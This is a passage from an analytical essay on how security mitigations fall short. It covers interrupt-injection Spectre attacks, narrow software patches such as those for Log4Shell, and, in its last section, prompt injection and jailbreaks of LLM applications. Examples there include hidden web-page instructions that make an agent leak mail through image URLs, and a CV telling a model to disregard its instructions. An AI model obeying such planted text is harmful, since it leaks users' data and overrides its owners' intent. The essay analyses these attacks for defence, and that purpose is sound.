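A neutralizing defence can also fail without any disturbance, if it never cleared some of the state that the branch will use. BHI, the incomplete IBPB and some of the Training Solo attacks are failures of this kind. But Trujillo and Yan classify Inception and the Training Solo attacks that used classic BPF as TONTOU attacks, so researchers had broken the shared assumption at least twice before anyone stated it. The responses dealt with the routes those attacks had used. AMD moved the clearing much closer to the return, and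 Intel advised clearing the history again after BPF programs had run, but both changes left a gap.

### Interrupts in the gap

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current work to handle an event, such as a key press, a network packet or an expiring timer. It can arrive at almost any point, including between the two instructions of Safe RET. Linux lets ordinary programs set timers to the nanosecond, so an attacker can make a request to the kernel and time an interrupt to arrive while the kernel is handling that request. The kernel runs its interrupt handler and then resumes where it stopped, but the handler's branches have changed the predictors. Developers had regarded these changes as harmless noise because the handler is part of the kernel.

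Trujillo and Yan tested the idea, which they call interrupt injection, on four processors with Linux's default defences turned on. They measured how often they could make an interrupt arrive during a chosen system call and how often an interrupt then led to the misprediction they wanted.

| Processor | Defence under test | Interrupts during the system call, at the best settings | Attempts that caused the misprediction |
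|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 (Ryzen 7 4700G) | Safe RET | 97% | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 (EPYC 9124) | Safe RET | 99% | 0% |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh (Xeon Gold 5220R) | Loop that clears branch history | 11% | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake (Ultra 9 285H) | BHI_DIS_S | 45% | 0.22% |

The low success rates in the last column still matter because an attacker can keep trying. Each run had 100,000 attempts, so even the lowest nonzero rate produced about 37 mispredictions per run. Trujillo and Yan checked that interrupts caused the mispredictions. They changed the test so that a misprediction would leave no trace if an interrupt had occurred, and the signal disappeared.

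On Intel, the attack relies on the handler's ordinary behaviour. If the same interrupt arrives before two different branches, it leaves a similar history before each, and the processor may use one branch's destination to predict the other's. To make the attack easier in their tests, the researchers added their own branches and disclosure gadget to the kernel and lengthened the gap. The results show that Intel's defences can fail, but nobody has yet leaked data from an unmodified kernel on Intel this way. An attacker would need to find a usable branch and gadget in the kernel, which Trujillo and Yan consider realistic because earlier researchers have found both.

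The Arrow Lake result surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found that BHI_DIS_S turns off history-based prediction in the kernel altogether. They repeated the test on Raptor Lake, an older Intel processor with the same control, and saw no mispredictions. They hypothesise that Arrow Lake implements BHI_DIS_S the way newer chips implement BHI_NO, which still allows history-based prediction. If so, a recorded status of "BHI_DIS_S: on" means different coverage on different machines.

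On AMD, the handler's normal behaviour isn't enough for the attack, because the attacker can't choose which addresses the handler leaves in the return stack buffer. Trujillo and Yan therefore used Inception to plant an address while the handler was running. Safe RET was meant to stop Inception, and it did as long as nothing came between the call and the return. The attack failed on Zen 4, where the version of Inception they used can't reach the top entry in the buffer. A newer version can under certain conditions, so they don't rule out an attack there.

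Zen 2 was the hardest target in one respect because its gap is only six bytes of code. Trujillo and Yan slowed the processor at that point by pushing the instructions out of its caches. Between 5% and 12% of interrupts then landed in the gap, but only about 2% landed there while the attacker also controlled the values the gadget needed.

That was enough for a complete attack on a machine running Linux 6.14. The attack first had to find the kernel's location in memory, which Linux randomizes at each start. This worked in all ten attempts and took a median of 548 seconds. The researchers then read 4,096 bytes of random test data at an average of 5.47 bytes per second, with 91.97% accuracy. In a separate test, they searched memory for the system's password file, which holds the administrator's password hash. They found it in five of ten attempts, and an attempt took 18 minutes on average. The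 attack is slow, but a password hash is short, and an attacker who shares a server may have days to read it.

### Why defences fail together

People often add a second defence in case the first one fails, but how much it helps depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of two defences has a 1 in 10 chance of failing against the next new attack. Both will fail 1 time in 100 if the failures are independent, but if both depend on the same assumption and fail exactly when it is false, the second defence adds no protection and both will fail 1 time in 10.

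The same applies to a company that buys servers from both AMD and Intel so that one flaw can't expose all of them. Safe RET and Intel's controls share a weakness, even though different engineers built them to protect different predictors. A list of known attacks would have made the two look like a good mix, because most of the earlier attacks in the table had broken only one defence each. Someone had to write down what each defence assumed and compare the assumptions to find the shared weakness.

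Defences that share an assumption can fail to different degrees. Trujillo and Yan built a complete attack only on Zen 2, and Raptor Lake passed the test that Arrow Lake failed. They think retpoline may also be vulnerable in theory, but it would be difficult to exploit because an attacker couldn't control the addresses that an interrupt leaves behind.

There is also no single repair. On AMD, the kernel can clear the return stack buffer again before it resumes from an interrupt. The equivalent on older Intel processors could help the attacker, because the clearing loop leaves an identical history every time and the attack depends on matching histories. Newer Intel processors have the Indirect Branch History Fence instruction, which should work according to its description. Blocking interrupts during the gap might be possible for Safe RET, though it would reduce speed, but with entry neutralization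 the kernel would have to ignore interrupts nearly all the time it was running. The class "attacks in the gap" is useful to someone looking for new attacks, but a team can't list the whole class under one mitigation.

### What the vendors mean by "covered"

Trujillo and Yan disclosed the attack to AMD and Intel on 5 February 2026 and to Arm on 21 April. AMD and Intel confirmed the underlying behaviour, but the three companies differed on whether anyone needed to act.

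AMD chose to fix Linux, with a kernel patch dated 2 June by its engineers Borislav Petkov and David Kaplan. If an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the patched kernel sets the registers as though the sequence had already finished and resumes without performing the return, so the attacker has no prediction to influence. Trujillo and Yan had suggested sending the program back to the start of the sequence, but AMD's patch moves it forward to the end. For AMD, "covered" therefore means that a particular piece of code stops the attack on machines that run it, which outsiders can test.

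It is harder to find out which machines those are. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), a bulletin dated 6 August, lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and attributes the problem to Linux's implementation of Safe RET. AMD writes that the researcher demonstrated the attack on Zen 1 and Zen 2, but the paper reports tests on Zen 2 and Zen 4. The Hacker News noted that the bulletin had no CVE ID, no link to the patch and no kernel version, so an administrator had to know the patch's title to check for it. A team that tracks its repairs by CVE ID would have had no ID under which to track this one.

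Even the patch's title could mislead. Linux 7.1.7 included the patch on 6 August (*ChangeLog 7.1.7*, 2026), but developers had already added an incorrect version to the older 6.6 series. On 7 August, Kroah-Hartman removed that version with the comment "It was incorrect" and added a "more correct fix" under the same title, without explaining the mistake (*ChangeLog 6.6.150*, 2026). Before then, anyone who searched a 6.6 kernel for the title could have found the incorrect version and recorded the attack as covered.

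Intel paid the researchers a bounty but told them that no mitigation was required, because practical exploitability "depends on many factors". It added that its existing guidance covers the category of attacks that includes interrupt injection. Jerry Bryant, by then a senior director of product security at Intel, told The Hacker News that this category was BHI and intra-mode branch target injection, in which the training and the misprediction happen at the same privilege level. He said Intel had seen no real-world end-to-end attack on its processors and planned no further guidance.

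Trujillo and Yan reply that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences don't prevent the attack. The Hacker News also found no mention of interrupts in the version that Intel last updated in May 2025.

Both sides may be right, because they are using "covered" differently. Intel means that it has published advice for the class of attack. Trujillo and Yan are asking whether a machine with the usual settings stops the attack. In the earlier notation, Intel has put the attack in V, and the researchers have shown that it is outside B(m) for the defences that Linux deploys by default. Intel's claim would be more useful if developers who followed its guidance ended up with a protected kernel. The history fence might protect the kernel on newer chips, but a developer who reads only that guidance has no particular reason to run the fence at the end of an interrupt.

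Intel's remark about "many factors" is a fair point about risk. Trujillo and Yan told The Hacker News that mispredictions are "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for a Spectre attack, though they believe a complete attack on Intel is possible. A company can reasonably decide not to defend against such a difficult attack. The accurate entry in its customers' records would then be "risk accepted", which, unlike "covered", gives them a reason to look again if someone builds a complete attack.

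Arm told the researchers that the attack, as they described it, counts as "passive leakage", which Arm does not "actively protect against". In August, however, Arm told The Hacker News that its existing guidance addresses the risks the researchers identified, since an attacker would not get direct, deterministic control over the predicted destination. These two answers are consistent only if Arm means that its guidance addresses every risk it considers serious enough to defend against. Trujillo and Yan didn't test any Arm processors, so their measurements can't show whether that judgment is right.

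By late August, MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reported that AMD's patch was available through ordinary operating system updates and that the researchers had published their code. With that code, other people can check the patch and Intel's customers can test their own machines.

### Predictions that outlive their code

Within two months, on 29 September, VUSec published *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), which describes a new variant that attacks just-in-time compilers. These compilers translate programs into machine code as the programs run. Browsers use them for JavaScript, and the Linux kernel uses one for BPF programs. When such a compiler replaces old code with new code at the same address, the processor runs the new instructions but may keep its old predictions about where to jump. An attacker can use those predictions to make the processor transiently enter the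 new code at the wrong place.

A defence that works when code runs from the start can fail if an attacker jumps past it. Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs in several languages, has a strict mode that adjusts every memory address an untrusted program uses, so that the program can't reach outside its own area. VUSec found a way to jump past the adjustment, but in its tests GraalVM's background activity erased the old predictions before the researchers could use them. They also found an attack on Firefox feasible but didn't complete one. Their working exploit against the Linux kernel read memory at 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors, despite all the defences in use. According to Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR*, every processor they evaluated was vulnerable, including models from Intel, AMD and Arm.

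According to VUSec, this isn't a TONTOU attack, because nothing had cleared the old predictions. The chip makers again said that suitable mechanisms such as IBPB already existed and that software developers should use them. This is more definite than Intel's claim about interrupts, because it gives developers a specific command to run. But IBPB has no effect until a program issues it, and the three software makers made different choices. In July, before the public announcement, Linux developers made the kernel run IBPB on all cores when a classic BPF program takes over memory in which earlier BPF code has run. Oracle randomizes where GraalVM puts its code, which makes the attack harder. Mozilla considered IBPB for Firefox but gave priority to keeping different websites in separate processes.

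Linux's repair depends on IBPB erasing the relevant predictions. The microcode fault that Wikner found in 2024 affected returns, so it doesn't show that the new repair is incomplete. But Linux now relies on IBPB to stop one more class of attack, so another gap in IBPB could expose BPF as well as the programs that IBPB already separates.

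## Patches that fix one case of a wider flaw

Linux developers have to work around processor flaws because they can't change the chip, but a software maker can correct a flaw in its own code and release a new version. However, it usually learns of the flaw from one working exploit, and the quickest way to block that exploit may leave the underlying mistake in place. The maker still releases the patch under the flaw's CVE ID, so customers who install it record the whole flaw as fixed.

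### Three levels of patch

Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, calls a patch complete only if it is correct and comprehensive. A correct patch leaves no way to exploit the vulnerability, and a comprehensive patch applies the fix everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants. She found that vendors often block only the path the exploit sample took.

Let e be the exploit that someone submitted, P the set of variants that reach the mistake by the same path, and V the set of all variants that depend on the mistake, so that e ∈ P and P ⊆ V. The three levels look like this on the profile page:

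| What the patch m does | What it achieves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the submitted exploit | e ∈ B(m) | Refuses the exact request `../../../etc/passwd` |
| Closes the reported path | P ⊆ B(m) | Refuses every name that contains `..` |
| Removes the root cause | V ⊆ B(m) | Resolves the path and opens the file only if it is inside the folder |

A vendor that reruns the submitted exploit and sees it fail has tested only the first level.

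Microsoft's first patch for splwow64, a Windows program that helps older applications print, did not remove the underlying flaw. Splwow64 copied data in memory in response to messages from other programs. It had higher privileges than Internet Explorer, but an attacker who had taken over the browser could choose what it copied and where. Attackers exploited this in 2019 with one type of message and in 2020 with another. In June 2020 Microsoft replaced the memory addresses in the message with offsets, which are distances from a starting point. According to Stone, this only changed how an attacker would trigger the flaw. Microsoft received a working example of the new method in September, and in January 2021 it released a patch that keeps every copy inside the message's own buffer.

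FreeType, a library that draws fonts, shows the difference between the second and third levels. Fonts can contain small images, and FreeType uses an image's width and height to decide how much memory to reserve. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that large dimensions could make this calculation overflow, so that FreeType reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The developers began rejecting images more than 32,767 pixels wide or high. But they checked copies of the width and height that FreeType had already cut to 16 bits, which can't hold a value above 65,535. An image 65,537 pixels wide therefore appeared to be 1 pixel wide and passed. FreeType then reserved memory for the narrow image and read in the wide one, a flaw that attackers exploited in 2020. The 2020 patch applied the same check to the original numbers. If the developers had done this in 2014, it would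 have stopped both attacks.

A patch can fail to stop even the exploit it was written for. JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer, frees memory that a script no longer needs, but it failed to track certain variables and so freed memory that the script could still reach. From 2018 to 2020, a single group of attackers exploited four versions of this mistake. One involved the list of values passed to a function while JScript sorted an array, and another involved the same values under individual names. Microsoft's first patch for the second of the four failed in this way, so Microsoft had to issue another in November 2019. The attackers changed only a few lines to move from one version to the next and reused the rest of their method.

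Some patches stop all the known variants without removing the underlying flaw. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) describes a SonicWall remote-access appliance that sent Java objects to the user's browser and rebuilt them when they came back, without checking whether anyone had altered them. An attacker could return a malicious object and run commands. In March 2024 SonicWall started encrypting the objects with a key that the appliance generates each time it starts. The appliance still rebuilds whatever it can decrypt, so another flaw that leaked the key would make the attack possible again. SonicWall released the patch without a CVE ID, and in late 2025 Google collected an exploit that still relied on the old flaw.

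### How often attackers return to a known flaw

Stone's 25% figure for 2020 comes from a small set of cases. She and her colleagues at Google made two later counts, the second in *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023).

| Period | Exploited 0-days that defenders detected and disclosed | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% |
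| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 resembled flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. In one case, Stone explains, Apple had fixed a buffer overflow by checking that a size was not too large, but it didn't check whether the size was too small.

None of the three reviews formally defines "variant". They use it to mean a close relative of a public flaw, which includes more than the flaws left by narrow patches. At least two of the 2022 variants were flaws that vendors had fixed properly and later reintroduced. One of the 2020 variants was in Apple's font code and resembled a flaw reported to Microsoft six years earlier. Both companies had copied the code from Adobe more than 20 years before, and Stone concedes that Apple couldn't necessarily have been expected to pick up Microsoft's fix.

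With so few cases, the increase from 25% to 41% could easily be due to chance. Google also suggests that defenders may have become better at recognising variants or at catching attackers who use them, although it thinks more exploitation and poorer patches probably contributed too. All three counts leave out undetected 0-days. Stone doubts whether attackers exploited one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox flaw that nobody has managed to trigger without shutting down the process.

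Google's reviews of 2023 and 2025 report 97 and 90 exploited 0-days but don't count the variants among them. Those totals also can't be compared with the original 2022 total, because *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) combined the records of two Google teams, which raised the 2022 total from 41 to 62. If the longer list includes all of the original 41, the share of variants in 2022 could be anywhere from 27% to 61%, depending on how many of the other 21 flaws were variants.

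Stone estimated in mid-2022 that better patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of that year's 0-days. This is plausible for those particular flaws, but the attackers might have found others. She also makes the more modest claim that a complete patch makes attackers start again with a new flaw and a new method, which takes time and money.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write logs. Until December 2021, it also evaluated expressions called lookups in the text it logged. For example, `${ctx:loginId}` inserts the login name the program has stored for the current user. Another kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface that fetches objects by name, including from remote servers.

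In the Log4Shell attack, an attacker typed a JNDI lookup into something the program would log, such as a search box, and named a server they controlled. Log4j contacted the server and ran the code it sent back. The attack depends on two steps, since Log4j has to evaluate the attacker's text as a lookup and JNDI has to fetch something from the attacker's server. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, likewise wrote on its security page that the first CVE ID exposed "two bugs". Three more CVE IDs followed within the month.

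| CVE ID | How the attack works | Release for Java 8 | What the release changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | A logged message contains a JNDI lookup | 2.15.0 | Turned off lookups in messages by default and limited JNDI to the same machine |
| CVE-2021-45046 | Data attached to a message contains a JNDI lookup | 2.16.0 | Removed lookups in messages and turned off JNDI by default |
| CVE-2021-45105 | Attached data contains a lookup that refers to itself | 2.17.0 | Stopped evaluating nested lookups outside the configuration |
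| CVE-2021-44832 | The configuration file names a remote JNDI source for a database | 2.17.1 | Limited such sources to Java's own protocol |

The developers of 2.15.0 assumed that an attacker's text could reach lookups only through the message itself. But programs can attach other data to each log entry, such as a login name, and an administrator can configure Log4j to insert that data with a lookup. If the login name was a JNDI lookup, Log4j evaluated it. People also found ways around the second defence, which limited lookups to the same machine. CVE-2021-45046 is therefore a true variant of Log4Shell, because it uses the same two steps with a different input.

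Apache first described the flaw left in Log4j 2.15.0 as a way to crash programs and rated its severity 3.7 out of 10. After researchers used it to run code remotely on macOS and several versions of Linux, Apache raised the score to 9.0. Anyone who had put off the next update because of the first score was still exposed to much the same attack they thought 2.15.0 had stopped.

Version 2.16.0 dealt with JNDI but still evaluated lookups in the attached data. An attacker could submit a lookup that referred to itself, and Log4j would keep expanding it until the program crashed. Field Effect, a security company, describes this third flaw as separate, not a variant of Log4Shell. The version numbers support that view: the crash affects releases as far back as 2.0-alpha1, while Apache lists Log4Shell only from 2.0-beta9. But both attacks need Log4j to evaluate text from an outsider. The crash is a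 variant of the first of Apache's two bugs and is unrelated to the second, so whether it belongs in the class depends on which bug the team uses to define it.

The fourth flaw is more clearly separate. It involves JNDI but no logged text, and the attacker needs permission to change the logging configuration, which already implies considerable trust. Apache now says reports that assume such access don't qualify as vulnerabilities.

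Apache also had to withdraw some of its advice to people who couldn't update at once, which was to turn off lookups in messages with the setting `log4j2.formatMsgNoLookups`. The setting didn't protect programs that logged text through certain other functions, such as `Logger.printf`, and Apache warned that there might be further gaps. Deleting the part of Log4j that performs JNDI lookups worked better because it removed the second step however the text arrived. But it left the first step in place, so outsiders could still crash the program or make private data appear in the logs.

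The records still disagree about which releases fixed the two flaws. Apache's security page originally listed 2.14.1 as the last version with the first flaw and 2.15.0 as the last with the second. A later edition lists both flaws in every Java 8 release before 2.17.0, perhaps because 2.16.0 still allows connections to remote servers if someone turns JNDI back on. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, gives 2.16.0 as the fix for the second flaw in its entry *CVE-2021-45046* (2021), last changed in October 2025. A team running 2.16.0 could mark the second flaw as open or closed depending on which page it consulted.

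### Searching for related flaws

Variant analysis is meant to find such flaws before attackers do. Stone recommends starting with the root cause, because an engineer who knows only how the exploit behaves doesn't know what else to look for. One method is to describe the mistake as a pattern and search the code for it, as GitHub and Microsoft do with stored queries. But a narrow pattern can miss variants. A query for variables that JScript fails to track while sorting an array would have missed the same mistake in its conversion of objects to text, which Microsoft also had to fix.

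Testing can find flaws that nobody has described. A fuzzer found several of the bugs behind Shellshock within a few hours. Stone suggests adjusting a fuzzer after each new report to learn why it missed the flaw. But fuzzers mostly detect crashes, and some serious flaws don't cause one. In 2019 two researchers reported that Chrome's JavaScript engine mishandled a loop whose counter started at minus infinity and increased by infinity. The sum isn't a number, but the engine assumed that the counter would always be an integer. The line of code that triggers this flaw has no visible effect, and an attacker needs many more steps to exploit it.

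People also find variants by reading the patch. Chrome's developers had added a check on the counter's starting value and its increment. In February 2020, after discovering that attackers had exploited the bug, Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero looked at the patch again and noticed that a script could change the increment while the loop was running. Changing a couple of lines made the exploit work again.

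A search for variants also has to cover other products. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, found attackers using Internet Explorer to disguise the type of a downloaded file. Its researchers then checked other Windows products for the same problem and found a similar flaw in the Edge browser, which Microsoft fixed in December 2024. In *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, Girnus (2025) blames such gaps on product teams that work separately and don't tell each other what they have fixed.

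AI systems could make all of these searches less work. As of January 2025, Girnus had seen no substantial contribution from language models to new vulnerabilities. By May 2026, Calif had used one to help build its attack on Apple's memory protection. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to find flaws and write exploits faster, and vendors to use AI agents to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. They give no figures, so we can't tell from their forecast which side will gain more. Both sides can start from a published patch, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Girnus reports that attackers sometimes get around a narrow patch within hours, which leaves little time for a vendor that begins its own search only after the release.

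### The case for a narrow patch

Vendors have good reasons to release a narrow patch first, most obviously speed. Stone acknowledges that protecting users quickly can conflict with repairing a flaw completely. Even a complete patch does nothing until it reaches users. In October 2022, Arm fixed a flaw in the graphics driver that many Android phones use. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by November, but Android didn't include the fix until the following April.

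A larger change is also more likely to break something. Weimer's change to bash stopped some existing programs from working, and when Log4j removed lookups from messages, anyone who used them lost that feature. Large patches can also introduce new vulnerabilities. Chrome's second fix for the infinity bug was deliberately more cautious, but it created another flaw that gave attackers more ways to confuse the engine.

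Microsoft prioritized speed when attackers bypassed SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns people about suspicious files from the internet. It patched one bypass, CVE-2023-36025, on 14 November 2023. The patch was narrow, and by December the Water Hydra group was using a new bypass against financial traders. Criminals spreading the DarkGate malware were using it too by mid-January. Microsoft released a partial fix on 13 February 2024 to stop the attacks under way, and a more comprehensive one on 9 April.

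Girnus says narrow patches waste companies' resources and give users a false sense of security, but he presents the February patch as a response to a real dilemma. Leaving people exposed until April would have been hard to justify. The November patch is harder to defend, because it led to a second round of attacks and two more updates.

Time pressure also can't explain why a flaw stays half-fixed for a year. Four of the variants in Stone's mid-2022 count resembled flaws that attackers had exploited in 2021, so vendors had had months after the first attacks to complete their fixes. She says vendors need more staff, better testing and different incentives, among other things.

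Vendors can also make a whole type of flaw harder to exploit, as Google did in Chrome. When it announced a defence called MiraclePtr in 2022, about half of the browser's known exploitable bugs involved the use of freed memory. Stone and colleagues found no such bug among the eight Chrome 0-days that attackers exploited in 2023. Attackers still used other kinds of flaw, and one year without such bugs doesn't prove that MiraclePtr stopped them, but the defence gives developers some protection when they miss a variant of this type.

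If a vendor releases a partial fix, its customers need to know that another is coming. Microsoft gave the April repair of SmartScreen its own ID, CVE-2024-29988, so a company that had closed its ticket in February got a new one.

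## Prompt injection and jailbreaks: one class or several

Microsoft could finish repairing SmartScreen because the mistake was in code its engineers could rewrite. When a language model follows text it should have ignored, its developers usually have no faulty line of code to correct. They rely on training, filters and limits on what the model can do, and each of these stops a different set of attacks. A team that writes "prompt injection: covered" needs to know which attacks count as prompt injection, and the best-known authorities disagree.

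A large language model (LLM) reads text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An application built on an LLM joins several texts into one prompt. The developer writes the **system prompt**, which describes the job. The user adds a message, and the application may add web pages, emails or files. An **agent** is an application that also lets the model use tools, for instance to search the web or send mail. The software runs each tool the model calls and adds the result to the next prompt.

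### Who attacks whom

**Prompt injection** is untrusted text that an application built on a language model wrongly follows as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the user supplies the text; in indirect prompt injection, a third party puts it in something the application will read. A **jailbreak** is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or filtered it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon.

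| Attack | Who attacks | Whose instructions the attack overrides | Whom it usually harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The application developer's | The company that runs the application, or people whose data it holds |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user's and the application developer's | The user |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model developer's | Anyone the user goes on to harm with the answer |

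The model's developer and the application's developer are often different companies. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can write its own system prompt, but it has little influence over what the model is trained to refuse.

### Three hard cases

A user can attack an assistant by direct injection or by jailbreaking it. In a scenario from OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, someone tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidelines, search private data and send emails. This is direct injection, because the company that runs the chatbot set those guidelines. If the same person persuades the chatbot to explain how to make a poison, that is a jailbreak, because the model was trained to refuse. One message can attempt both. If the user runs the assistant at home and wrote the system prompt, only a jailbreak is possible, because the rules in the prompt are their own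 and they can edit them.

The second case is a web page or message that makes an agent leak its user's mail. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives the example of an attacker prompting a model in an email program to forward certain emails to the attacker's inbox. OWASP describes a less noticeable method, in which a page's hidden instructions make the model put an image in its summary. If the image's web address contains text from the user's conversation, the user's software sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Both are clearly indirect injection, and neither involves an action that a model should refuse in general, because people routinely forward mail and look at images.

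A document that contains a jailbreak is harder to classify. NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, since a third party can use the same methods as a user, such as asking the model to play a role or writing in an unusual encoding. Suppose a stranger plants such a document where a user's assistant will read it, and the user receives abusive or dangerous advice. The attacker and victim are the same as in indirect injection, but the result is the same as in a jailbreak. Now suppose the user wrote the document and uploaded it to get past a filter that checks only chat messages. This is an ordinary jailbreak delivered in a file. The two documents could be identical, so nobody could tell the cases apart by reading them.

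The cases are easier to sort by asking separately where the text came from and what it achieved.

| Source of the text | The model gives an answer that its developer wanted it to refuse | The application acts against the wishes of its owner or user |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection |
| A third party | Document that carries a jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |

Defences tend to apply to one row or column of this table, and seldom to all of it. A filter for dangerous answers applies to the whole first results column, wherever the text came from, while a rule that strangers' emails can't trigger any tools applies only to the bottom cell of the second results column.

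### How OWASP, NIST and Willison divide the attacks

OWASP has the broadest definition of prompt injection, which ranks first in the 2026 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, as it did in the two earlier editions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines it as input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The possible results include harmful content, so this definition covers most jailbreaks of an application. Earlier editions made the link explicit. OWASP (2023) described direct injection as "jailbreaking" the system prompt, and according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*, the 2025 edition calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection.

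OWASP defines injection by its effect, so an injection doesn't need an attacker. In another of its 2025 scenarios, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a model for help and triggers it.

The OWASP list is meant to help developers and security teams set priorities, and broad or overlapping entries do little harm for that purpose. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists sensitive information disclosure second and excessive agency third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The agent that leaks mail belongs under both of these entries as well as under prompt injection. The software vendor Respan adds that OWASP moves the risk to a separate list for agents once the model has tools and a memory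 between sessions, and advises people to read both lists.

The ranking rests on judgment. OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' views with thousands of recorded incidents, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded incidents if attacks were rare, and the count alone doesn't show which explanation is true.

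NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the access the attacker needs, to give researchers and the people who manage AI risks a common vocabulary. A "direct prompting attack" requires only the ability to send the model queries, whereas indirect injection requires control over something the model will read. Direct prompting attacks include jailbreaks, which aim to get around restrictions on the model's output, and direct prompt injections, in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. These two categories overlap whenever someone jailbreaks a chatbot that has a system prompt. NIST accepts such overlaps and lists some attacks several times, because one technique can serve different goals.

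In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, reserves it for attacks on applications that join untrusted text to a trusted prompt. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety restrictions built into the model itself. He worries that developers who think of injection as a way to make a chatbot say something embarrassing may decide that it doesn't matter to them, and then build an assistant that leaks its users' email. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* also treats the two as distinct techniques, although attackers can use either to help with the other.

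Willison's division is the most useful of these for choosing a defence, because it sorts attacks by whose trust the attacker abuses. But it doesn't give a single remedy for each class. A shop can stop a customer from reading other people's orders by limiting what the chatbot can look up, but that limit wouldn't stop a web page from making the chatbot give false answers.

### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

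The word "injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, which parameterized queries prevent by keeping a visitor's text from being run as a command. NIST says many attacks on LLM applications exploit a similar flaw, because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against taking the comparison further. David C had noticed many security professionals with web application experience making this mistake.

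David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that databases separate instructions from data and LLMs don't. A database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Because the engine handles the two differently, developers can enforce the separation. An LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to favour some passages, mark other passages as data, or look for suspicious wording, but these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection the way parameterized queries mitigate SQL injection.

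David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an established term for a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into making a request on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because its owner can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but can't remove the risk. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for an LLM.

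He cites Arm's memory tagging as another technique that separates data from instructions at the root, but the comparison doesn't hold up well because the tags in Apple's version don't mark anything as an instruction. Parameterized queries are the better example, and they are enough for the argument.

### The argument and the four premises

We can check the NCSC's conclusion against the premises for relying on one mitigation. Let the supposed necessary step s be "the model treats the attacker's text as an instruction", and let m be anything that acts on the model or on the text it reads.

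The first premise, that every known variant needs s, looks true by definition, but nobody can say exactly when s has happened in a language model. A database, by contrast, either parses some characters as a command or doesn't. David C's main example is a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate. Suppose another CV falsely claims that the candidate has already passed the first interview. That claim is a statement, not an order, but it could raise the score just as well, and whether it belongs in the class depends on how one interprets the wording.

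The second premise is false, because nothing inside the model prevents s. Training and marking only make it less likely. The third is doubtful for agents, which keep adding new text to the prompt. NIST describes injections in which the first text sends the model to another page with further instructions, and others in which the model itself decodes a disguised command. A filter applied only to the original text would not check the further instructions or the decoded command.

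SQL injection and prompt injection differ most on the fourth premise, which is about variants that nobody has found. The argument for the placeholder didn't depend on what the visitor typed. For prompt injection, David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". Tests on known phrasings therefore can't establish this premise.

The NCSC's case is therefore strong against any claim that a filter or a better-trained model covers all prompt injection. It applies only to current LLMs, since a future design might carry instructions and data separately, and David C says only that full mitigation may never come. It also doesn't show that every LLM application is unsafe. The argument fails for this choice of s, but a developer can choose another. If V is "attacks in which untrusted text causes the application to send private data to a stranger",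 the necessary step is sending the data, which ordinary code does and can be written to block.

NIST and the NCSC hold similar positions despite their opposite remarks about SQL. They agree on the cause, and NIST also advises application designers to assume that injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted sources. They differ over whether to stress the similar cause or the different remedy, and the remedy is what matters when deciding what a mitigation covers.

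### Training a model to rank instructions

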